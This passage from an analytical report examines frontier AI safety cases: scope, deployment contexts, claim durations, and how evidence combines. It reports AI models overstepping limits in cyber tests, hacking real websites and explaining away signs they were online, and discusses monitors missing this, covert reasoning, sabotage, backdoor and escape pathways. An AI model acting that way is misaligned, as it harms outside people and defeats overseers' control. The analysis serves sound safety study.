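For known misalignment, *p* is 1, because Anthropic has observed it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of an AISI hacking test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the cyber safeguards used in Anthropic's general releases were off. The incident became public only after mid-July, and Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts when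 it published its risk report.

Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions in nine of 43 runs, which would refute a claim that it would not do so. These runs do not contradict Claim 2, because nothing catastrophic happened. A claim about expected catastrophic harm can be true even if the model often behaves badly, so it can fairly describe the risk but is a poor guide to how the model behaves.

Claim 7 carries more weight than its position suggests. Anthropic considers eight pathways to catastrophe:

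- half-hearted work on safety research
- targeted sabotage of that research
- backdoors in code that would help future misaligned models
- poisoned training data for future models
- escape to outside computers
- unauthorised operation inside the company
- interference with research at other AI developers
- interference with decisions in major governments

Mowshowitz objects that ruling out eight threats gives little evidence about a ninth if the developer designed its precautions with those eight in mind. He compares the eight threats to exam questions the student has already seen. His example of a missing threat is the failures at OpenAI that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Much of the harm there was a by-product of agents pursuing their tasks, and few of the agents intended it.

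### Why the words cannot simply be multiplied

The table gives its judgements in words, so readers will supply their own numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which standardises such words in its reports, uses "unlikely" for any probability up to 33% and "very unlikely" for anything up to 10%. On that scale, Claim 3 would still be true if the chance of severe hidden misalignment were 10%, which few people would find reassuring. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 10,000 would think the claim is much stronger.

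The vagueness gets worse when claims are combined. Under Claim 3, Anthropic gives four lines of evidence about unknown severe pervasive misalignment:

| Evidence | How likely the misalignment is on this evidence |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | unlikely |
| Experience with training processes designed to produce misaligned models | somewhat unlikely |
| The training of the current models | somewhat unlikely |
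| The alignment assessment of the current models | unlikely |

None of the four supports "very unlikely" by itself, though together they might. Their probabilities should not be multiplied, because they are four estimates of the same thing. Multiplying works for a chain of events that must all happen, as in the formula for scheming. If "unlikely" means 10% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, multiplying here would wrongly give 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100. Similarly, if four weather forecasters each give a 30% chance of rain, the chance of rain is not 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If they all looked at the same satellite picture, it is still 30%.

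Separate pieces of evidence can make a conclusion stronger, but the calculation has to go through odds. Start from even odds that the model is misaligned. A line of evidence that would leave a 10% chance multiplies the odds by 1/9, and one that would leave a 30% chance multiplies them by 3/7. If the four lines are independent, the odds become

1/9 × 3/7 × 3/7 × 1/9 = 1/441

or a probability of about 0.2%. So "very unlikely" can follow from weaker judgements. The result depends on the starting point, however. For somebody who began at 30%, the two "somewhat unlikely" lines changed nothing, and the same four judgements combine to about 3%, more than ten times as much.

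It depends even more on independence. Imagine that there is a 10% chance that the model can hide its misalignment from every check, and that such a model would look equally good on all four lines whether or not it was misaligned. Starting again from even odds, the final odds are

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/441 ≈ 0.102

or a probability of about 9%. That is some forty times the earlier figure and hardly better than the "unlikely" that two of the lines gave separately. More evidence of the same sort would barely help, because the remaining doubt is nearly all about whether the model can hide.

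The 10% in this calculation corresponds to Claim 1, under which strong covert capabilities are only "unlikely". Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. The evidence for Claim 1 is that the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave. This evidence comes from tests, so it has the same circularity as the earlier inability arguments. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its analysis, that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

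The four lines could also fail together for reasons unrelated to hiding. If all of Anthropic's models learned the same flaw from similar training, neither its experience with earlier models nor its inspection of the current training would reveal it. The evidence about training is otherwise welcome, since it is the closest thing in Claim 3 to the reasoning about development that Feakins and colleagues find lacking in alignment safety cases. The alignment assessment has a separate weakness, because a company that knows what it will measure may end up training models to do well on it. Mowshowitz reports that Claude raised this concern in its own review of the risk assessment, which Anthropic printed.

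A similar problem affects the multiplication of *p*, *h* and *u*, which is valid only if each factor is conditional on the earlier ones. Suppose safeguards stop 90% of the harm from misaligned models in general, but only 20% of the harm from models whose misalignment no test detected. If there is a 1% chance that such a model exists, a developer using the general figure would multiply 1% by 10% and get 0.1%. The correct calculation is 1% times 80%, or 0.8%.

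Mowshowitz rejects Claim 6 because, if pervasive misalignment exists and Anthropic doesn't know about it, then detection has already failed, and safeguards that rely on it have probably failed too. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice. In one of its evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and the company found out only through a later review prompted by the events at OpenAI.

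Anthropic seems to have allowed for some of this. According to Mowshowitz, the eight claims taken at face value would make the risk from naturally arising misalignment on the listed pathways "very low", but the company settled on "low" because it had become less certain. He agrees with the adjustment and adds that Claim 8 would have required it anyway, since the total risk can't be "very low" if deliberately engineered misalignment alone carries a "low" risk.

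### Agreeing with the claim for different reasons

METR reviewed Anthropic's argument in October. The best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The reviewers called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

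The review was fairly light, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut parts of it but did neither. The reviewers criticised the argument freely, which makes their agreement with the conclusion more credible, although they had no way to check the evidence themselves.

A headline such as "METR agrees that the risk is low" would be accurate but would leave out most of this. The following example, with invented figures, shows why the reasons matter. Two reviewers estimate the yearly risk from the same model.

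| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is severely misaligned | 2% | 20% |
| Chance that it is capable of a catastrophe, if misaligned | 10% | 0.2% |
| Chance that the safeguards fail, if it is capable and tries | 10% | 50% |
| Risk from this model | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Risk if the next model has a 20% chance of being capable | 0.04% | 2% |

Two reviewers can agree that the risk is 0.02% for different reasons. Reviewer A trusts the developer's training and safeguards, while reviewer B thinks the model is too incapable to cause harm. If the developer then builds a more capable model with the same training methods and safeguards, A's estimate might double while B's rises a hundredfold. Their estimates would then differ by a factor of 50, although both reviewers have changed their minds only about what the model can do.

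The contrast between Anthropic and METR is less stark because Anthropic's argument also relies on limited capabilities, through Claim 1. But the parts that might carry over to a stronger model concern alignment and mitigation, and METR found those the least convincing. Someone who accepted the August claim for METR's reasons has little reason to think it will still hold after the next large improvement in capability. Anthropic could extend the claim with more confidence if its evidence about earlier models and training methods still applied.

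METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low in that domain as well, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a disagreement can have immediate consequences, because whether a threshold has been crossed can determine which precautions a company must take, even when everyone agrees about the risk.

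A top-level claim would be more useful if it included the main reason for believing it. For example, Anthropic would commit to more by saying "the risk is low because these models cannot yet evade our monitoring" than by saying only "the risk is low". A reviewer would then know to reconsider the claim if the next model could evade monitoring.

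## Who uses the system, where and under what safeguards

The deployment context is the part of the scope that specifies who can use the system, how, and with which safeguards. The same model can be safe enough in one context and far too dangerous in another, so a developer that leaves the context vague has claimed little. For example, the claim "These models cannot evade our monitoring" applies only to models that are being monitored, so it does not cover a stolen copy or an unmonitored test run.

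### What goes into the scope

Buhl and colleagues ask for three things:

- A detailed description of the system (its architecture, training and safeguards) and of the intended deployment. The developer might release the weights, for example, or keep them and offer access through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model on the developer's own servers.
- An overview of the changes that the case already covers and those that require an updated case. Further training after release is one possible change, and opening the system to more people is another.
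- Any other limits, such as an expiry date, assumptions, and uses that the case excludes.

In one sketch of a free online system, an AI assistant watches for usage policy violations and flags them to a member of staff. If that person stops reading the reports, the safety case no longer describes how the developer runs the system, even though the model hasn't changed.

Buhl and colleagues give medical diagnosis as an example of an excluded use. Suppose a system has 10 million users, and 5% of them ask about their symptoms regardless of the terms of service. The exclusion would leave half a million people outside the safety case without making any of them safer. Buhl and colleagues accept that the developer may have to explain how it will prevent excluded uses.

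Buhl and colleagues also give the example of assuming that a safeguard resists jailbreaking, meaning attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. This is a large assumption, because in a case that relies on safeguards it is most of what the developer has to prove. Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to judge whether the assumptions are reasonable. Clymer and colleagues are stricter and require the developer to justify its claims about the deployment before considering what the AI systems might do. Their examples of such claims are that the weights are secure from human attackers and that companies with permission to fine-tune the model will follow the terms of service.

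A lot can depend on the security of the weights. In the earlier uplift example, the assistant adds 0.03 expected catastrophes per decade with its safeguards and 0.30 without them, and the limit is 0.05. Let *q* be the chance that thieves copy the weights at the start of the decade and pass them to everyone who wants them. The added risk is then

0.03 × (1 − q) + 0.30 × q

which stays within the limit only if *q* is below about 7%. A developer that simply assumes secure weights has set *q* to zero. If the true figure is 20%, the added risk is 0.084 and the claim fails, even though the safeguards work exactly as well as the tests showed.

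### A model, a product or everything a developer runs

"The system" can mean the trained model alone, a product built around it, or all the AI that a company operates. Clymer and colleagues use the term "AI macrosystem" for a collection of AI models, ordinary software and people. Their example is OpenAI's deployment of GPT-4, which includes millions of running copies, the contractors who review flagged outputs, and the protocols for changing the scope of the deployment. The "deployment setting" is whatever the macrosystem interacts with, such as users, online services and physical infrastructure.

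A claim about a product can rely on filters and reviewers but covers only that product, while a claim about the model alone has to hold wherever the weights are used. A developer might offer one model as a chat assistant, as a coding agent and through an API, with separate monitoring for each. A user banned from the chat assistant could carry on through the API. A more careful user could split a harmful task between two products, so that each monitor saw only a harmless-looking half. The developer could have a good safety case for each of the three products and still miss these risks.

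Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer first divide the macrosystem into subsystems, such as an agent and the classifier that monitors its outputs, and assess what each could do alone. The developer then looks for ways in which several subsystems could cause a catastrophe together. This seems right, though the second step could be enormous for a company with dozens of products. Buhl and colleagues treat a safety case as an assessment of an individual system and leave company-wide policy to the safety framework. A reasonable compromise would be a safety case for each product, plus one argument about how the products interact.

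Under Clymer and colleagues' definitions, the developer's responsibility extends beyond the boundary of the macrosystem. A macrosystem causes a catastrophe if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the direct involvement of AI systems that are part of it "or originate from" it. If thieves copy an AI system from the company's servers, the copy originates from the macrosystem, so the harm it does still counts.

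Ibrahim Habli, who also co-wrote the paper by Feakins and colleagues, takes a wider view with other safety engineers in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The argument covers the whole system in its setting, including the people and organisations around it, with the safety of the AI model as one part. It is meant for narrow AI tools as well as products built on frontier models.

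Testing a model alone cannot show how often its errors will reach patients, because that also depends on how a hospital uses it and who checks its answers. Suppose a language model gets a drug dose wrong in 1 of every 1,000 answers. If it drafts letters for a doctor to sign, and the doctor catches 95% of the errors, then 1 letter in 20,000 goes out with a wrong dose. If the same model answers patients directly on a night-time phone line, they hear a wrong dose in 1 of every 1,000 answers, a rate twenty times higher.

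It is less clear who could write such a case. The hospital knows its wards but not how the developer trained the model, and the developer may not know that the hospital is a customer. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a clear scope would help, because companies building on another developer's model could see which uses to avoid and which risks they have to address themselves. The whole-system view is harder to apply to a chat assistant, because anyone can use it for anything, in almost any setting.

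### From open weights to the training run

Developers can make a model available in very different ways, and each one requires them to show something different.

| Context | Who can use the model | What the developer still controls | What the safety case has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads it | Nothing about the copies | No modified copy is dangerous enough to matter |
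| Public API | Anyone with an account | The weights, filters, monitoring and bans | The safeguards hold up against a very large number of strangers |
| Vetted users | People and organisations the developer has approved | The same, plus the choice of users | Vetting keeps attackers out, and accounts stay in the right hands |
| Internal use | Staff, and the AI agents they run | Nearly everything | Agents with access to the company's systems do not abuse it, or staff stop them |
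| Training and testing | Researchers and automated processes | Nearly everything, if containment holds | An unfinished model cannot do serious harm from where it is |

Only an inability argument covers every case in the table. Clymer and colleagues have the red team assume that the model is unrestricted, for example because the developer has released its weights. If the model could not cause the harm on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power, it could not do so behind an API either.

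A safeguards argument covers only the contexts in which the developer controls the model. Classifiers, monitoring and account bans run on the developer's servers, so they have no effect on a copy running on someone else's. Refusal training is built into the weights, but anyone who has them can remove it with further training. A developer with an excellent safety case for its API would need an almost entirely new one if it decided to publish the weights.

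A safety case for open release also has to cover more because the developer cannot take the model back. If a customer finds a dangerous use of an API, the developer can block it within hours. With open weights, the safety case has to account for any tools and training methods people invent later. Clymer and colleagues require an inability argument to hold while people modify the model during the deployment window, which has no obvious end for open weights.

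A public API lets the developer respond to misuse, but it also gives many people access to the system. Clymer and colleagues warn that users may collectively put more effort into finding jailbreaks than the evaluators did. For example, 20 testers working for a month would spend about 3,200 hours looking for jailbreaks. If the product has 10 million users, and 1 in 1,000 of them spends an hour a month trying to get round the safeguards, those users would spend a total of 10,000 hours each month.

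Rare failures also show up more often as the number of requests grows. Suppose a model misbehaves badly once in every 100 million requests. This would happen about once every three years if a company's staff made 100,000 requests a day, but ten times a day if the public made a billion. Internal use can therefore go very well for months and still give the developer little evidence about how a general release would go.

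Vetting reduces the number of attackers, but it may not reduce the risk if approved users get a less restricted model. Suppose 1,000 attackers each have a 1% chance of success with the public version, which gives 10 expected successes. Vetting keeps out 95% of them, but the other 50 get a version with fewer filters and each have a 30% chance of success, which gives 15. The developer would need evidence about the people it had approved as well as about the model.

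Internal use involves the fewest people but can give a model the most power. An agent at an AI company may be able to change the company's code, start experiments or help train its successor, which no outside customer could let it do. Deployment contexts therefore can't be ranked simply from dangerous to safe. Testing only what customers could do with a model doesn't show that it would be harmless with access to the company's own systems.

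OpenAI's policies treat internal use differently from release. OpenAI says the risk process in its Frontier Governance Framework applies to models it has deployed externally and "in some cases" to internal ones, when the risk comes from the model getting round oversight. This does not clearly cover an employee who uses an unreleased model to plan an attack. The Preparedness Framework's rules for Critical models do cover development, and OpenAI applies them whether or not it plans to release the model.

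### Narrow and wide scopes

A safety case is easier to defend when its deployment scope is narrow. Buhl and colleagues point out that frontier systems are general-purpose and that developers have mostly released them for open-ended use, so nobody can examine every way they might cause harm. If the systems become more capable, developers may have to write safety cases for particular applications instead of for general release. For example, an assistant that only translates restaurant menus could cause a catastrophe in few ways, and a reviewer could probably consider them all quickly.

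The disadvantage of limiting a safety case to particular uses is that people will use a general-purpose system for whatever it can do. If a safety case covers translation and programming, which make up 80% of requests, the requests most likely to cause a catastrophe are probably in the other 20%. The developer could truthfully claim that the system is safe for the covered uses, but a reader would learn very little about the danger of releasing it.

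Writing "not for use in biology" in the scope narrows the developer's claim but leaves the system unchanged, so it doesn't reduce the risk. The risk falls only if the developer narrows the system itself, by blocking biology questions and showing that the block works. The developer will then lose biology students as users. Buhl and colleagues expect wider scopes to benefit both companies and society where assurance is possible, because they allow more beneficial uses.

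A developer can also begin with a narrow context and widen it as evidence comes in, updating the safety case each time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes something similar. The company gave some of its staff access to a model it had trained to work on long tasks. The staff ran into new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access and used the failures to develop new tests.

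That is a good argument for starting with internal use, but internal use provides more evidence about some risks than others. Staff who use a model for their daily work may find that it oversteps its instructions. They will learn much less about how it responds to criminals, because they have no reason to act like them. Months of uneventful internal use would therefore support a wider claim about misalignment better than one about misuse.

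### Claims about training

The two 2024 papers that most later work builds on treated deployment as the main decision for a safety case to inform. Buhl and colleagues noted that a safety case could also inform the decision to begin a training run, and recommended sketching the argument during development. Clymer and colleagues thought developers could adapt their framework to deciding whether to continue training. By 2026, the need for safety cases covering training had become pressing.

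The main concern is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. These tasks now often involve running code and using tools, so a model can affect other computers long before it has any customers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a "north star" but doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

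The proposal covers more than Critical models. According to 卜's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation must cover alignment training, containment and real-time monitoring. Another staff member then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the training run. OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines at the time of the report.

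The dissent report resembles the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues proposed, except that the critic works for the company. A single doubtful reviewer can veto a run that everyone else supports. But everyone with a veto is a senior manager at a company that needs the next model, so it would help to know how often they use it.

A claim about a training run covers a system that changes while the claim is in force. Suppose a developer plans to save 50 versions of a model during a run and asks to continue after testing the first ten. The claim has to cover 40 versions that do not exist yet. Test results for version 10 are useful, but version 40 may be much better at hacking. The developer can forecast the later versions' abilities, or it can show that the containment would hold even against a much stronger model. The containment argument seems safer because it doesn't depend on an accurate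 forecast.

Many of the changes OpenAI made in August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, were also to containment and monitoring. Its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI extended it to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that the monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The company also introduced network controls designed so that no single compromised program could open a way to the internet.

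OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes closed off from other systems. For internal deployment, it tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely, and for external deployment, it protects against misuse and misalignment at scale. The division is sensible, but someone has to notice when a model moves from one stage to the next. Clymer and colleagues count testing a model in a less secure environment than before as internal deployment, so a developer could deploy a model by accident under their definition.

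### When the isolation is missing

Something similar happened to Anthropic when it ran cybersecurity tests in an environment built by its partner Irregular. Anthropic's instructions to the models described a simulation without internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about the connection. The connection led to the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July and a fourth disclosed in September.

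As is usual in tests of capability, the models ran without their cyber safeguards. Anthropic comments that this is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Isolation was therefore the condition on which everything else rested. Imagine that Anthropic had written a safety case for the tests, with the top-level claim that they would do no serious harm to outsiders. The effect of the missing isolation would depend on where it appeared in that case:

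| How the case treats isolation | What follows when the isolation is missing |
|---|---|
| It does not mention isolation | The claim is false |
| It assumes isolation | The claim can still be true, but it does not apply to the tests that took place |
| It argues for isolation, with evidence | A reviewer has a chance to find the mistake beforehand |

The claim "If the environment is isolated, the tests are harmless" may well remain true when the environment is open, but then it protects only the person who wrote it. The evidence for isolation need not be elaborate. Anthropic's list of measures that would have helped reveal the problem sooner includes carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs live.

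The same mistake also weakened other defences. A well-behaved model might stop when it reaches a stranger's computer, but these models had been told that they had no internet access. One of them did stop once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and found that they would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A developer would have been wrong to count containment, the model's own caution and these monitors as three independent layers of protection.

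Whether the faulty connection counts as part of the system also depends on how the developer defines the system. If the system is the model, the connection is outside it and belongs to someone else's set-up. If it is the macrosystem, it includes Irregular's environment and the people at both companies who were supposed to check that environment, so the developer has to argue that the checks work. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

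Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it disclosed in July. In this respect, the unreleased model in the laboratory had weaker safeguards than the released model available to paying customers. A safety case that starts at release omits the risks that arise during earlier testing.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had changed its mind. It found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It still believed that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

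If the connection was the only problem, fixing it restores the safety case for the tests and doesn't affect other safety cases. But if the models were also reckless, any claim that relies on their good behaviour is weaker than before, including claims about contexts unrelated to these tests. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is probably true of most customers, but security professionals who attack systems with permission would give a model much the same instructions as the testers did.

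A developer can reduce the risk by improving either the isolation or the model. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. If 1 test environment in 100 had a faulty connection, and every run in it resembled the simulation, the chance of a harmful action per run would be 0.8% for Mythos 5 and 0.3% for the newer models. Better checks that cut faulty connections to 1 in 1,000 would lower the Mythos 5 figure to 0.08%. Anthropic cautions that the simulation may not predict real behaviour well, but a model would still have to take harmful actions a tenth as often to match the effect of those checks.

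Checks of this kind would not have helped in AISI's test of Mythos 5, where internet access was intentional. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts this test with the misconfigured ones. A safety case for the AISI test would have had to show that the model would stay within its instructions with full internet access, or that someone would stop it in time.

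## How long the claim holds and what ends it

A developer can claim that somebody would stop a system in time only if it knows how much time there is. Attackers find new jailbreaks, programmers build better software around a model, and the developer keeps training it, so a true claim may become false within months. A safety case can limit the period its claim covers in four ways, which a developer can combine.

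| Limit | What ends the claim | What the developer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | A date | How much the risk could change before that date |
| Capability buffer | Improvements beyond a set allowance | How much the system has improved since the tests |
| Rolling forecast | A forecast that risk could pass the limit before the developer can respond | How fast risk could rise, and how long a response takes |
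| Trigger | A specified event, such as a new kind of attack | Whether the event has happened |

### A fixed window

Clymer and colleagues define the deployment window as the period in which the AI systems operate in their deployment setting. Regulators would have to reassess the systems before extending the window, much as companies in other industries must renew their certificates.

A risk limit per window does little to limit total risk unless the length of the window is fixed too. If the limit is 0.1% per window, a developer with twelve one-month windows could impose a risk of about 1.2% over the year (1 − 0.999¹²), while a developer with a single one-year window could impose only 0.1%. A limit per year would remove this loophole, and developers could still use short windows to avoid having to predict far ahead.

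The prediction is hard because the system may change after the developer tests it. Clymer and colleagues imagine a system that keeps learning from its users. After training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors, it might infer steps towards a weapon that it did not know before. To claim inability for the whole window, a developer can keep testing the system after release, or forecast the system's abilities and show a margin of safety. The developer measures this margin by giving the system easier versions of the dangerous task. A system that manages only the easiest version has a larger margin than one that narrowly fails the dangerous task itself.

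Clymer and colleagues also want auditors to monitor the system throughout and revoke its certificate immediately if new evidence invalidates the safety case. A claim with a one-year window could then end sooner, but the end date still matters because the claim expires then even if the auditors have missed a problem.

### A buffer for improvements

The illustrative safety case by Buhl and colleagues includes a buffer for improvements to the system instead of an end date. One part of the buffer covers a year of expected gains from better prompts and scaffolding (software built around the model, such as tools that let it run code). The other part covers further training, measured against 10% of the computing power used for pre-training, or 10²⁵ of the imagined system's 10²⁶ operations. Once the system has passed these buffers, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

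The sketch describes the second part as additional training using "over 10%" of pre-training compute. Buhl and colleagues presumably mean up to 10%, because "over 10%" sets no upper limit for training to exceed.

Suppose a system scores 60 on a test of hacking ability and the capability threshold is 80. The developer expects scaffolding and prompts to add 1 point a month, so it allows 12 points for the year, plus 5 for further training. The total is 77, below the threshold, so the developer releases the system.

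If scaffolding improves twice as fast as expected, the system gains the 12 points in six months, and the new safety case is due then. A developer that waited the full year could have a system scoring 60 + 24 + 5 = 89. A year of *expected* gains is therefore an amount of capability rather than a length of time, and the developer can tell when the system has gained that much only by repeating the tests with the newest scaffolding.

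The allowance for training is easier to check, because developers know how much computing power they have used. But computing power doesn't measure how much a model's abilities have changed. A short training run on hacking exercises might raise the hacking score more than a run ten times as long on general text, so retesting would be sensible after any training aimed at a dangerous skill, however small.

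A year seems like a long time given the pace of AI progress in 2026. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports results on RLI, a benchmark of paid remote work. The best model in October 2025 completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard, and the best model eight months later completed 16.1%. These scores don't show how quickly a buffer runs out, because they come from different models and the buffer covers improvements to the same model. A successor would need its own safety case anyway, and many models may have successors long before a year has passed.

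The buffer still matters for older models that stay in use, and growth in 2026 makes it harder to set. A developer would naturally estimate next year's gains from last year's, and that estimate is too low when progress speeds up.

A developer that expected scaffolding to improve twice as fast as before could double its allowance for scaffolding so that its claim still holds for a full year. In the example, it would set aside 24 points for scaffolding and 5 for training, so it could release only weaker systems, those that score below 51. Or it could keep the smaller allowance and write a new safety case twice a year. If it did neither, its one-year buffer would be too small more often.

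### A forecast as long as the response

In the misuse sketch by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, the developer has to forecast risk only for as long as it would need to respond. After release, the red team keeps searching the internet for jailbreaks and buying them on the dark web. The developer enters the results into the uplift model to estimate the added risk, and checks that this risk will stay below the threshold T for the next month. The month is an arbitrary placeholder for the time the developer would need to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

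The condition can be written as

R + ΔR(L) ≤ T

where *R* is the current upper bound on the risk, *L* is the response time, and *ΔR(L)* is the most that the risk could rise during that time. Suppose the bound is 0.6T and the risk could rise by 0.2T a month.

| Response time | Highest risk before the response takes effect | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.8T | Yes |
| 2 months | 1.0T | Just |
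| 3 months | 1.2T | No |

The developer that needs three months to respond fails the condition today, although the risk is still well below the limit. It should have started to respond when the bound reached 0.4T. It could also meet the condition by responding faster, without changing the model or its safeguards. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues suggest that developers rehearse their response before release, and on this account a successful drill is evidence for the top-level claim.

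The sketch is inconsistent about when the response begins. In the summary, the developer corrects the deployment within a month of identifying risk "increasing towards the threshold", but in the full version, the month starts when the developer identifies risk above the threshold. Only the first wording supports the top-level claim. With the same figures, a developer that followed the second would let the risk reach 1.2T before the correction took effect, and the claim would be false for a month.

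Estimating the worst rise is the difficult part, because a universal jailbreak, which gets an assistant to answer almost any question, could defeat the safeguards overnight. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues simulate this with attackers who start at different times and safeguards that all fail at once. The rate of successful attacks does not jump immediately, because each attacker still needs months of work. In their example the risk takes three months to pass T, so a one-month response is fast enough.

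The simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people attempt an attack or when. This seems too generous, since news of a working jailbreak might well attract more attackers. The sketch also leaves out harms that take only days, for which a month would be too slow.

The three months run from when the jailbreak appears, but the one month runs from when it is discovered, so the developer has two months to notice it. One break-in during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, in April 2026, went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the office of Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives who has been pressing the company about the break-ins. This was an accident in testing, and a company may watch its public products more closely. But if a developer took as long to notice a jailbreak in the simulated case, its response would arrive after four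 months, a month too late. The response time *L* should therefore include the time it takes to notice the jailbreak.

The forecast also relies on the safeguards staying in place. The sketch's evidence for this is the developer's own policies and a judgement that no outsider seems likely to be both able and motivated to remove the safeguards. But safeguards can be missing without an outsider removing them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to make biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. A safety case that covered those chats and assumed working classifiers would have been wrong from the start, and no forecast of attackers' progress would have revealed the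 error.

### Events that end the claim

Some changes, such as novel cyberattacks, are too unfamiliar to forecast, so the template by Goemans and colleagues relies on the developer to notice them and act. The developer monitors both its system's use and cybercrime more broadly, with help from government agencies and groups that share information about threats. A revision protocol covers updates to the safety case, and an emergency protocol covers taking the system offline.

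Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters, or reasons the claim might fail despite this evidence. Harm could arrive faster than the people monitoring can respond, and developers have strong incentives not to shut down a product. The template leaves both for a full safety case to address.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) expands this part of the template with invented numbers. The developer claims that it needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the system offline. Detection takes up to one day, revising the safety case up to five, and the shutdown up to one. A side-claim is that each step follows the last without delay. If the company's lawyers took a week to approve the shutdown, every step could meet its own deadline and the seven-day claim would still be false.

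The seven days matter because of a second claim, that a novel attack made with the system's help would do no more than $1 billion of damage in that time. The evidence is that no past novel attack did more damage than this in the seven days *after its detection*. That leaves out damage done before detection, although the seven days are supposed to include detection time. Past attacks may also be a poor guide to attacks made with an AI system's help, which are the ones this branch is meant to cover. And taking the system offline does not stop malicious software that is already spreading.

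Barrett and colleagues think it quite likely that the doubt about detection would remain, because attackers try to stay hidden and have sometimes exploited security flaws unnoticed for long periods. The claim that every novel attack will be detected within a day is very strong. A weaker claim, such as that any attack that has caused $10 million of damage will be detected, might be easier to defend and would fit the purpose better.

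They also tried to estimate how likely each defeater is to hold. Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played experts such as economists and futurists and revised their answers over several rounds. The final estimates were 71% for harm outpacing the monitors and 67% for the incentive against shutdowns. These figures deserve little weight. Repeated runs gave similar answers, which shows only that the method is consistent. Seven of the eight defeaters tested came out between 62% and 73%, so the panel barely distinguished between very different doubts.

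The doubt about incentives is harder to remove by engineering. In the expanded template, a successful test of the emergency protocol supports the claim that the developer would take the system offline within a day. Barrett and colleagues add the defeater that staff would not follow the protocol under pressure. A drill shows that the switch works, but it costs almost nothing, while a real shutdown might cost the company much of its revenue.

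Hosted models can go offline quickly. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were shut down days after their launch, following an export-control directive. That shutdown is weak evidence of what a company would do without a directive. Giving the shutdown decision to an outside auditor, as Clymer and colleagues propose, would help more than another drill. So would a rule that access lapses after a trigger unless someone signs a justification for continuing, because executives who want to keep the product running would have to put their reasons on record.

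A trigger is also useless if nobody knows which claims it affects. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a partly automated system for tracking this, based on methods from self-driving cars. The system links claims in the safety case to indicators that the developer measures during deployment, and the paper uses the cyber template as its worked example. For instance, the developer could link the claim that a system scores below 40% on a set of hacking tasks to the latest test result. If a new scaffold raises the score to 45%, software can flag that claim and every claim that rests on it, and the developer can see within minutes that the top-level claim has lost its support.

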